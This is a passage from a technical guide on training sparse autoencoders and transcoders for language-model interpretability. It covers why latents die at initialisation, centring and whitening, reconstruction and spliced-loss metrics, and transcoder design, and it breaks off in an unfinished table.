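$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

At initialisation, the biases are zero and each encoder direction $w_i$ is a random vector of length 1. The pre-activation then has a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

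$$\pi_i = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

In $d$ dimensions, the projection of a random unit vector onto a fixed vector is approximately normal. Across latents, the shift therefore has mean zero and standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a typical latent, the signal has a standard deviation of $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$ across tokens.

A latent with a negative shift survives if the signal exceeds the shift on at least one token. The largest signal among $N$ tokens is about $C$ standard deviations, with $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26. A latent never rises above zero if its shift is below $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$, and dividing by the standard deviation of the shift gives

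$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The dimension $d$ cancels, so the formula applies to models of any size.

With TopK, a latent also has to rank among the $k$ largest of $m$. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much that nearly the same latents win on every token. The others have to reach the shift that only $k$ of the $m$ latents exceed, which is $t_k\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$ with $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/m)$. Replacing zero with this value in the same argument gives

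$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

For $k = 64$ and $m = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. At $\gamma = 5$, the formulas give $\Phi(-0.85) \approx 20\%$ and $\Phi(1.57) \approx 94\%$.

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 | Latents left alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% | about 1,300 |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | about 130 |
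| no upper limit | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

The TopK column includes the latents that never rise above zero. A longer window only slightly reduces deaths of this kind. At $\gamma = 5$, lengthening it from 10,000 to 1 million tokens lowers the predicted ReLU share from 23% to 17%.

### How well the formulas predict death

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 combinations of model and layer. Without fitting, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the observed share of dead latents was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. In synthetic data, where the researchers set $\gamma$, it was 1.0. One layer each of AlphaFold3 and ESM3, both with $\gamma$ near 15, started with about 98% of latents dead, as the formula predicts.

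The TopK formula is close only when $\gamma$ is above about 3. The ReLU formula predicts too many deaths when the activations have heavy tails, because rare large signals keep some latents alive. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of about 4.3.

Large differences in overall length between tokens inflate $\sigma$ and make $\gamma$ look too small, even though a token's length does not change which latents rank highest on it. The researchers therefore normalised each token before measuring $\gamma$, but trained on the original activations. Without this normalisation, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was negative (−0.61).

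### Why training and AuxK recover so little

In synthetic runs at $\gamma = 20$, latents that were positive but never in the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps. The winning latents first learned to reproduce the average activation. Their values then fell, which let other latents into the top $k$. Latents whose pre-activations were negative on every input revived only as $b_{\text{dec}}$ learned the average and the encoder began to subtract it. Freezing $b_{\text{dec}}$ kept these latents dead.

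The bias learns slowly because its gradient, unlike the gradient on an encoder weight, does not grow with the size of the input. The live latents therefore reproduce the average first, which removes most of the error that would have trained the bias. With all other weights frozen, the bias reached 99% of the average in about 120,000 steps, but in normal training it reached only about 87% after a million steps. At a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, between 75% and 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

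Large activations add to the delay. AlphaFold3's average activation has a length of about 80,000. Adam moves each bias entry by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, an entry can move by about 30 in 100,000 steps. In three real models, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance it needed to move after 100,000 steps. Scaling the activations down should shorten the distance, but it does not change $\gamma$, so the same latents still start dead.

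AuxK does not help latents whose pre-activations are always negative, because its ReLU sets their values to zero before they contribute to the reconstruction of the error. It also does not speed up the bias. It helps indirectly: when the winning latents weaken, some latents with pre-activations near zero fall below it and die, and AuxK gives latents in this range a gradient that keeps them positive. This prevented nearly all such deaths up to a $\gamma$ of 20 but almost none at 30, where most latents with negative pre-activations had been dead from the start. On the worst models, more than 75% of latents stayed dead even with AuxK.

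Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients did not solve the problem either. They suspect that the exponential function makes the gradient too small when pre-activations are far below zero. Because the method scales the combined output of all dead latents, those with pre-activations near zero also receive most of the signal. A latent at −10 contributes only $e^{-9}$, or about 0.01%, as much as one at −1.

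### Centring and whitening

If the average activation causes the deaths, subtracting it before training should prevent them. The encoder already subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$, so starting $b_{\text{dec}}$ at the average centres the activations without adding computation at run time. Centring cut the share of latents dead at initialisation from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. In a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centring.

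The centred dictionaries were also more useful. Simon and colleagues counted a biological concept as captured if at least one latent detected it well. On ESM3, a centred dictionary with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73. In synthetic data, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest decoder direction was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

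The choice of which centre to subtract from the activations matters when a few tokens have extreme activations. In a layer of DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead at initialisation without centring. Subtracting the arithmetic mean raised this to 92%, because the extreme tokens had pulled the mean away from the ordinary ones. Subtracting the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, left no latents dead. Computing it took only 500 tokens. The mean and the geometric median nearly coincided on 15 of the 19 models tested.

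Two recipes from earlier in this section address this problem. Gao and colleagues initialise $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the geometric median, and Anthropic's encoder biases cancel each latent's shift automatically. In a transcoder, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is added to the output, so centring the input requires either a separate constant or an encoder bias initialised to $-W_{\text{enc}}\mu$.

For the genomic model Evo1, centring reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation only from 96% to 73%. Four of the 4,096 principal components carry 99% of the variance, so the few latents aligned with them are selected over the others on every token. *Whitening*, which rescales the data to have equal variance along every principal component, reduced the share to zero. But it also changes what the dictionary learns, because the loss then penalises an error in a low-variance direction as much as one in a high-variance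 direction.

Simon and colleagues suggest computing the effective rank, a count of the directions that carry the variance, to decide when to whiten. They expect centring to leave many dead latents when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimension. But in three of the eight layers they list below that limit, centring left fewer than 3% of latents dead. It therefore makes sense to centre first and whiten only if many latents are still dead.

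Centring is mostly an easy precaution for language models. It made little difference for GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and the researchers could train dictionaries without dead latents on every language model they tried. But these models were all small or fairly old, so the effect of centring still needs to be measured on newer ones.

### Dense latents

A dense latent fires on a large share of all tokens, for example more than 10%. A large average activation creates dense latents by the same mechanism as dead ones. The shifts it causes are symmetric around zero, so under a plain ReLU, equal numbers of latents start always on and always off. At $\gamma = 15$, 39% start always on and 39% start always off, so only 22% fire on some inputs and not others.

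Dense latents also have other causes. Gao and colleagues found many when $k$ approached the dimension of the activations, as with $k = 512$ in GPT-2 small. In early 2024, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the L1 penalty in ReLU SAEs with a tanh penalty. The new SAEs recovered more of the loss at the same L0, but they had many more high-frequency latents and were much harder to interpret. Raising the penalty didn't remove these latents, and the team set the idea aside. Anthropic's 2025 recipe uses a tanh penalty again, now with JumpReLU, so a histogram of firing rates is especially worth checking there.

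### A diagnostic sequence

1. **Measure the activations.** After filtering, normalise each token in a sample and compute $\gamma$ and the effective rank.
2. **Test the untrained dictionary.** Run 100,000 tokens through it. Count the latents whose largest pre-activation is below zero, and separately those that are sometimes positive but never fire. If more than a few per cent are dead, start $b_{\text{dec}}$ at the geometric median and count again. If many of the second kind remain, consider whitening.
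3. **Track the count in training.** A window of 10 million tokens lasts about 2,440 steps at a batch size of 4,096, so there is no reading before then. An early spike is normal. If the count keeps rising with the sparsity coefficient, raise the coefficient more slowly or lower its final value. If it rises while the coefficient is constant, try a lower learning rate.
4. **Add a revival loss if necessary.** AuxK is the cheapest option with published evidence on large dictionaries.
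5. **Compare the histograms of firing rates before and after.** Revived latents should fire at ordinary rates. A cluster that fires once in several million tokens, or a new group above 10%, means that the dead count has improved without adding useful latents.
6. **Inspect the dense latents.** If a dense latent's decoder direction is close to the average activation, the latent is doing the work of the bias, and centring should help.

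A small share of dead latents does little harm to reconstruction. In Gao and colleagues' fitted scaling law for GPT-4 at $k = 32$, the part of the error that more latents can remove is proportional to the dictionary's width to the power −0.16. If dead latents affect the error as missing latents would, losing 5% of the dictionary raises that part of the error by about 0.8%. Losing half raises it by 12%, and losing 90% by 45%. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, 5% dead leaves about 70,000 live ones, and the researcher can delete the dead ones after training.

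Even a moderate share of dead latents can distort a comparison between training methods. If one method leaves 2% of latents dead and another leaves 40%, the first dictionary has 1.6 times as many live latents as the second at the same nominal width, so their scores should be plotted against the number of live latents.

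## Measuring reconstruction and its effect on the model's loss

Researchers can score a trained dictionary in two ways. They can compare its output with the activation it is meant to match, or they can replace the activation with that output, run the rest of the language model, and compare the model's predictions with its original ones. This replacement is called *splicing*.

### Squared error and explained variance

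The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ over a set of test tokens. Some code also divides by the number of dimensions, so two libraries can report values for Gemma-2-2b that differ by a factor of 2,304. The MSE also depends on the scale of the activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes both problems:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2}$$

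Here $\mu$ is the average activation. A dictionary that always outputs $\mu$ has an FVU of 1, and a perfect one has an FVU of 0. Explained variance, often written $R^2$, is 1 − FVU. For a transcoder, the target $y$ and its average replace $x$ and $\mu$.

The formula divides the total error across all dimensions by the total variance. Some code instead computes a ratio for each dimension and averages the ratios, which can give a very different number. Suppose one dimension has variance 100 and error 1, and another has variance 1 and error 0.5. The formula gives 1.5/101, or 1.5%, while the average of the ratios is 25.5%.

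FVU doesn't show which part of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct. One dominant direction can push explained variance close to 100% while the SAE misses much of the rest. Explained variance can also mislead in comparisons between language models. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports that $R^2$ in the middle layers can rise with model size at fixed sparsity because the variance of the activations grows, even as the spliced model's behaviour gets worse.

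### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The rise in this loss after splicing measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text.

The rise can miss large changes. Suppose the original model gives 50% to the correct token, 40% to a second token and 10% to a third, and the spliced model gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. The loss on this token is the same, although the model now ranks the alternatives differently. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions, with $p$ from the original model and $q$ from the spliced one:

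$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.4 ln 4 + 0.1 ln ¼ ≈ 0.42. KL divergence is never negative, but the rise in loss is negative if splicing improves the predictions. If the original model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of next tokens, the two measures would be equal on average.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it hides |
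|---|---|---|
| MSE | How far is the output from the target? | the scale of the activations |
| FVU | What share of the variance is missing? | whether the model uses the missing part |
| Rise in cross-entropy | How much worse does the model predict the text? | changes among the tokens that did not come next |
| KL divergence | How far do the predictions move? | whether they became better or worse |
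| Loss recovered | How does the damage compare with removing the activation? | the size of the damage itself |

### Loss recovered depends on the baseline

Loss recovered divides the rise in loss by the rise from a much cruder intervention, called *ablation*:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

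Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, and rises to 3.1 with splicing, 5.0 with zero ablation, or 3.4 with mean ablation.

| Baseline | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 1 − 0.1/2.0 | 95% |
| Mean ablation | 1 − 0.1/0.4 | 75% |

The dictionary and the increase in loss are the same in both rows, so a percentage means little without its baseline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used zero ablation but think mean ablation is better justified. As L0 approaches zero, a dictionary outputs little more than its bias, which is close to the average activation. Its score against mean ablation then falls towards zero, as it should for a dictionary that explains nothing, but its score against zero ablation stays positive.

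In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, Conmy worried about interpreting a dictionary with only about 79% loss recovered, like the narrow one that Anthropic mainly analysed in 2023. He wanted more than 90%, since zero ablation is such a weak baseline. With the invented numbers, a score of 79% against zero ablation would mean that the loss rises by 0.42. Mean ablation raises it by only 0.4, so a constant vector would do better than the dictionary. A score of 90% would mean a rise of 0.2, which is only 50% against mean ablation, so it doesn't guarantee quality either.

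The baseline also varies widely between parts of a model. Gemma-7B's normal loss is 2.5426, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues published its loss after zero ablation at several sites. The last column below gives the score a hypothetical dictionary would get at each site if it raised the loss by 0.01 there.

| Site | Loss after zero ablation | Score for a rise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 13 | 2.5566 | 29% |
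| MLP output, layer 13 | 2.5878 | 78% |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 26.1114 | 99.96% |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 30.3588 | 99.96% |

Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 therefore makes the model far worse than random guessing, and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. For this reason, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that the raw increase in loss may be more informative, because it can be compared across sites in the same model. At a single site, all three measures rank dictionaries in the same order.

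A score can exceed 100%, as happened with dictionaries for the attention output at layer 27 of Gemma-7B. The text used for the SAEs differed from the model's training text, and on the SAE text even mean ablation lowered the loss.

### Converting the damage into pretraining compute

A rise of 0.1 in the loss is hard to judge on its own, so Gao and colleagues convert the spliced loss into the pretraining compute needed to reach the same loss. With their dictionary of 16 million latents spliced in, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% when measured against zero ablation.

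The conversion from loss to compute uses a curve of loss against compute for models of the same family. If loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05, a rise from 3.0 to 3.1 corresponds to (3.0/3.1)²⁰ ≈ 52% of the original compute, and a rise to 3.2 to about 28%. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) describes an SAE on GPT-2 XL that raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06. Zero ablation gave a loss above 10, so the SAE recovered about 97.5% of the loss. On the assumed curve, a loss of 3.06 corresponds to about 30% of the original compute.

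The result is sensitive to the shape of the curve, and few outsiders can fit one for a given open model. Models with equal loss can also have different abilities, because the spliced model may have lost one skill completely and kept the others. The measure is still useful because percentages close to 100 can make a reconstruction look better than it is.

### Why a small error can do large damage

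Some directions of an activation affect later layers more than others. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and no effect on later layers. The second is either +0.5 or −0.5, equally often, and later layers multiply it by 8 to get the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens. The model then gives the correct token a probability of 98.2%, for a loss of 0.02.

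| Dictionary | FVU | Loss after splicing |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect on the first coordinate, outputs 0 for the second | 0.25% | 0.69 |
| Error with standard deviation 3 on the first, perfect on the second | 9% | 0.02 |

The dictionary with the far smaller squared error makes the model's predictions no better than chance, while the other does no damage. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues argue that ordinary training has this bias toward small squared error, since it neglects features that have small activations but strongly influence the output. Their Gradient SAEs also account for how activations affect later computation.

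Gao and colleagues found that MSE closely tracked both KL divergence and the rise in loss when they varied only a dictionary's width at fixed L0. But at the same MSE and L0, TopK dictionaries had a lower downstream loss than those with other activation functions. MSE is therefore a reasonable proxy for how much a dictionary degrades the model's output when comparing dictionaries trained with the same method, but a poor one when comparing different methods.

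In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raised the KL divergence and the loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. A random direction mostly misses the directions that the model uses, so this gap alone doesn't show that SAE errors are unusually harmful. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, cite two follow-up studies in which the gap disappeared when the random error pointed along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors are therefore probably no worse than other errors along directions in which real activations vary, but treating them as random noise would underestimate the damage.

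### Training on the model's output

Researchers who care about the downstream effect can train on it directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) proposed *end-to-end* SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Training splices the SAE's reconstruction into the model and minimises the KL divergence from the original model's output, plus a sparsity penalty. The loss has no term for reconstructing the activation itself.

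According to a summary by Apollo Research, where much of the work took place, ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small and a tiny story-writing model needed more than twice as many active latents as end-to-end SAEs for the same downstream performance. But the end-to-end SAEs reconstructed the activations at every later layer much less accurately. The spliced model may therefore reach similar predictions by a different computation, which is a serious problem for explaining the original one. End-to-end SAEs also learned quite different latents across random seeds. A commenter on the summary found that latents from different seeds also fired on less similar sets of tokens than they did with ordinary SAEs.

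The team's preferred version adds the reconstruction errors at later layers to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \lambda\,S(z) + \beta \sum_{j > \ell} \|x_j - \hat{x}_j\|^2$$

where $\ell$ is the layer with the SAE and $\hat{x}_j$ is the activation at layer $j$ after splicing. This version needed about as few active latents as the pure one, while its later activations were about as close to the original as those of an ordinary SAE.

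End-to-end training takes a lot of compute. In a presentation of the work, Braun and colleagues said it was 2.5 times slower. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, shows how the compute used to run the language model can grow by a factor of 48. Each step needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which take about four times the compute of one forward pass. The model also has to run to the end instead of stopping at a middle layer, which doubles the compute. Six SAEs can no longer share one set of activations, which multiplies it by six. End-to-end training also rules out shuffling individual activations, because the model needs whole sequences.

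Karvonen's cheaper alternative trains an SAE normally and adds the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss at this stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

with $\alpha$ recomputed for every batch and treated as a constant. The two terms then have equal size, and their average equals the original MSE, so an existing sparsity coefficient keeps its effect. A fixed coefficient would be harder to choose, because the ratio of MSE to KL ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, layer and normalisation. The learning rate starts at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and falls linearly to zero.

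The short finetune removed 20% to 50% of the rise in loss on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at $k$ = 40, 80 and 160, but was worse at $k$ = 20, where it hadn't fully converged.

Much of this gain seems to come from a simple correction rather than new latents. A rank-2 adapter, which is a very small trainable change to the SAE's weights, achieved more than half of it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adapts the language model to a fixed SAE. This also lowers the loss, but the researcher is then no longer studying the original model. When Karvonen combined several such corrections, the total gain was barely larger than the gain from one alone, as one would expect if they all fix the same error.

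On a set of interpretability benchmarks, finetuning ReLU SAEs to lower the spliced loss made them better at detecting known concepts but worse at removing spurious correlations. The finetune makes sense for work that depends on accurate splicing, such as tracing circuits. However, the spliced loss is no longer an independent test once it is part of the training objective, so a comparison should state which dictionaries were trained on it.

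### What the reconstruction error contains

Adding latents may not remove all of the error. The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 dictionaries includes a term that doesn't depend on the number of latents. At $k = 32$, this term is an FVU of about 0.20, and a dictionary with 16 million latents has a total FVU of about 0.30. If the law holds for larger dictionaries, about two thirds of that error would remain however many latents were added. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that sparse latents don't capture.

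Engels and colleagues studied the error in released SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by fitting a linear map from activations to the SAE's errors. On new tokens, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of the variance explained in most cases. Shrinkage does not explain the result, because if the reconstructions were simply too short, the predicted error would point along the activation, and its cosine similarity with the activation was only about 0.5.

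The linear part of the error suggests that SAEs are missing whole subspaces. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel to the architecture to carry this information. The nonlinear part is harder to remove. In the middle layers they examined, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, while the linear part shrank. When they trained new SAEs on each part, the nonlinear one had a higher FVU (0.59 compared with 0.54) and slightly less interpretable latents. This is some evidence that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features.

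Both parts of the error increase the model's loss. When the researchers added one part back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. Larger SAEs also reconstructed poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a researcher can train a small SAE first to find the texts on which a full-sized one will probably do badly.

The error can matter more on a particular task. In circuit graphs, researchers often include an *error node*, which holds the difference between an activation and its reconstruction. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines a circuit in Gemma-2 2B that makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. Removing the error nodes destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of SAE latents in later layers repaired it. One hypothesis, based on this circuit alone, is that the errors contain intermediate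 steps of features that SAEs capture only in later layers. The average rise in loss over ordinary text would not have revealed the problem.

### A measuring protocol

1. **Use held-out documents.** Split the data by document. Run the original and spliced models on the same tokens, compute the difference for each token, and estimate the uncertainty across documents. Engels and colleagues used 300 sequences of 1,024 tokens.
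2. **Test chat as well as web text, and report them separately.** A dictionary trained on web pages may do badly on chat, and an average over both kinds of text could hide the failure.
3. **Use long contexts.** The Gemma Scope researchers found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, so Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 positions of every sequence. A test on 64-token sequences would contain only such early positions. Report the error by position.
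4. **Report first tokens separately.** Compute FVU without them, and then for them alone. Measure the spliced loss once with the original activations left in place at these positions and once with every position replaced.
5. **Use the dictionary as it will run in practice.** For BatchTopK, test with the fixed threshold instead of the batch selection, and measure L0 on each kind of text.
6. **Train several seeds.** Three runs of each recipe give a rough idea of the spread. A difference between two recipes that is smaller than the spread between seeds doesn't establish a ranking.
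7. **Compare at equal L0.** If no dictionary has exactly the right L0, interpolate between two on logarithmic scales. With an FVU of 0.22 at an L0 of 80 and 0.18 at 120, the estimate for 100 is about 0.197.
8. **Publish the raw losses.** Give the original, spliced, zero-ablated and mean-ablated loss, along with KL divergence and FVU. Readers can then compute loss recovered against either baseline.

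### What a sparsity-reconstruction curve can decide

Suppose dictionaries A and B read the same site, have the same number of live latents and had the same training budget. If A's curve of FVU against L0 is lower at every L0 by more than the spread between seeds, A reconstructs the activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. If the same is true of the curve of the rise in loss against L0, A also preserves the model's predictions better. If the curves cross, which dictionary is better depends on L0.

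The curve does not fairly compare dictionaries of different widths. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider dictionary has a looser information bottleneck. Choosing 32 active latents from 1,048,576 instead of from 32,768 conveys about 160 more bits per token, because each of the 32 choices has 32 times as many options. That alone would improve FVU somewhat.

A curve also combines the quality of the decoder directions with that of the encoder. *Inference-time optimisation* can separate the two by keeping the trained decoder, discarding the encoder, and searching for the best sparse combination of directions for each activation. In tests on a one-layer model, Google DeepMind found that the decoder of an SAE with an L0 of 99 gave the best results even when the search used far fewer latents. A sparse SAE that does well on the ordinary curve can therefore have worse directions than a denser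 one. This agrees with the toy results in which too low an L0 produced mixed latents. But the search doesn't show how an SAE will behave in use, because it often selects different latents from the encoder, and the two methods' values for weakly active latents were barely correlated.

The curve's most important limitation is that it cannot show whether the latents match the model's features. A correct dictionary can have a higher error than a mixed one at the same L0, as in the toy models, and an SAE can reconstruct well without recovering any of the true features. The choice of vertical axis can also reverse a ranking, since sparsified neurons can score better than a trained dictionary on KL divergence but worse on FVU. A researcher who wants to steer a model or name its concepts should use the curve to discard clearly worse dictionaries, then choose among the rest by testing their latents.

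## Training transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Transcoders use the same sparsity rules, optimiser and AuxK loss as SAEs. But because a transcoder's input and target are different vectors, the scaling and the starting weights have to change, and some groups also change the architecture.

### Scaling, starting weights and the skip connection

An MLP block's input and output can differ greatly in size, so each needs its own scaling constant. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) scales each layer's inputs and outputs separately so that both have an average norm equal to the square root of the dimension. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions, MLP inputs with an average norm of 160 and outputs with an average norm of 8. The target norm is 64, so the constants are 0.4 and 8. If the researcher used 0.4 for both, the outputs would have an average norm of 3.2 instead of 64. The squared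 errors would then be 400 times smaller, and an L0 penalty would be 400 times as strong relative to them.

After training, the researcher multiplies $W_{\text{enc}}$ by the input constant and divides $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ by the output constant. Filtering also has to cover both inputs and outputs. Zhuo and colleagues drop a token if its input or output norm at any layer is more than 20 times the batch mean, which removes almost only first tokens.

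Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose, as in an SAE, no longer makes sense when the two apply to different vectors. Researchers have tried several other starting points:

- Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, set the decoder to zero and its bias to the average MLP output. The transcoder therefore begins by predicting the average on every token. On the first step only the decoder side learns, because a latent's encoder gradient is proportional to its decoder direction.
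- Zhuo and colleagues draw both matrices at random.
- Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, start each encoder direction at the input direction of one of the block's own neurons, plus 10% noise, with the decoder at zero. Training reached the same loss faster and left fewer dead latents.

Paulo and colleagues also add a *skip connection*, a plain matrix that carries the input straight to the output:

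$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A plain transcoder with 32 active latents can respond to small changes in its input along at most 32 directions, while an MLP block can respond along many more. For example, if part of what the block does is halve every coordinate, a few active latents can't reproduce that, but the skip matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can. For a transcoder with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, this matrix adds only about 1% to the parameter count. However, $W_{\text{skip}}$ is dense, and the list of active latents doesn't show what it computes. Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work.

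Circuit studies usually replace the MLP block at every layer with a transcoder, and the errors compound. If 36 transcoders each add an independent error of the same size to the residual stream, the total error is √36 = 6 times as large as one of them. The total can be larger still, because each later transcoder receives an input that earlier errors have shifted, but was trained only on the original model's activations.

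### The first trained transcoders

Two groups had suggested transcoders before anyone studied them closely. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained ReLU transcoders with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They wanted to describe how an MLP block behaves on all inputs. With one SAE before the block and another after it, the effect of an early latent on a later one passes through every neuron, so it depends on the input. A researcher might see a "Polish surname" latent activate a later latent on one sentence without knowing whether English surnames would do the same.

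With transcoders, the direct effect of latent $i$ on latent $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is a simple product:

$$\text{effect} = z_i\,(d_i \cdot w_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is the first latent's value, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $w_j$ is the second latent's encoder direction. The dot product $d_i \cdot w_j$ depends only on weights. If it is 0.4 and $z_i$ is 3, the first latent adds 1.2 to the second latent's pre-activation. Dunefsky and colleagues extend the formula to effects that pass through attention heads.

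The same idea gives a quick way to interpret a latent in the first layers, called a *de-embedding*, which takes the dot product of the latent's encoder direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it detects surnames, mainly Polish ones.

Dunefsky and colleagues judged the interpretability of 50 latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same layer's MLP input, without knowing which was which. They found 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable, a difference that chance could easily produce. The interpretable latents differed more in kind, as 16 from the SAE but only 6 from the transcoder seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context.

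### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Paulo and colleagues ran a larger comparison of TopK dictionaries, each trained on 8 billion tokens. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict which text excerpts activate the latent. The detection score is the percentage of correct predictions on a balanced set, so random guessing scores about 50%. The loss columns show the percentage rise in cross-entropy after splicing.

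| Model | k | Detection: SAE | Detection: transcoder | Detection: with skip | Loss: SAE | Loss: transcoder | Loss: with skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7 | – | 83.8 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7 | – | 79.4 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
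| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8 | – | 79.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Skip transcoders did better than SAEs in every row on both measures. On Pythia-160M, the only model in the table with results for plain transcoders, plain transcoders achieved most of the gain in interpretability but damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs did. Their loss also unexpectedly got worse when *k* rose from 32 to 64, which suggests that these runs were noisy or poorly tuned.

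Part of the interpretability gap may arise because these SAEs encode the MLP output, while the transcoders encode the MLP input. Dunefsky and colleagues used SAEs on the MLP input to avoid that difference, and found SAE and transcoder latents about equally interpretable. But the two studies also differ in method and sample size, so they don't establish whether the different inputs contribute to the gap.

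In the other tests, SAEs and skip transcoders scored about the same at detecting known concepts and showed absorption about as often, though the absorption measurement was noisy. Paulo and colleagues conclude that researchers should train skip transcoders instead of SAEs on MLP outputs. They also suggest replacing a series of residual-stream SAEs with skip transcoders, because SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn very similar latents, whereas SAEs on neighbouring MLP blocks learn different ones.

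### The loss and size of a cross-layer transcoder

The training loss of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) adds up the squared errors in its predictions of all the layers' MLP outputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}\|_2^2$$

The separate scaling matters more here than for a single transcoder. Without it, the layers with the largest outputs would dominate the sum.

A cross-layer transcoder for a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, so the number of decoders grows with the square of the depth. Qwen3-8B-Base has 36 layers and 4,096 dimensions. With 32,768 latents per layer, each encoder or decoder matrix has about 134 million parameters.

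| Dictionary | Encoders | Decoders | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
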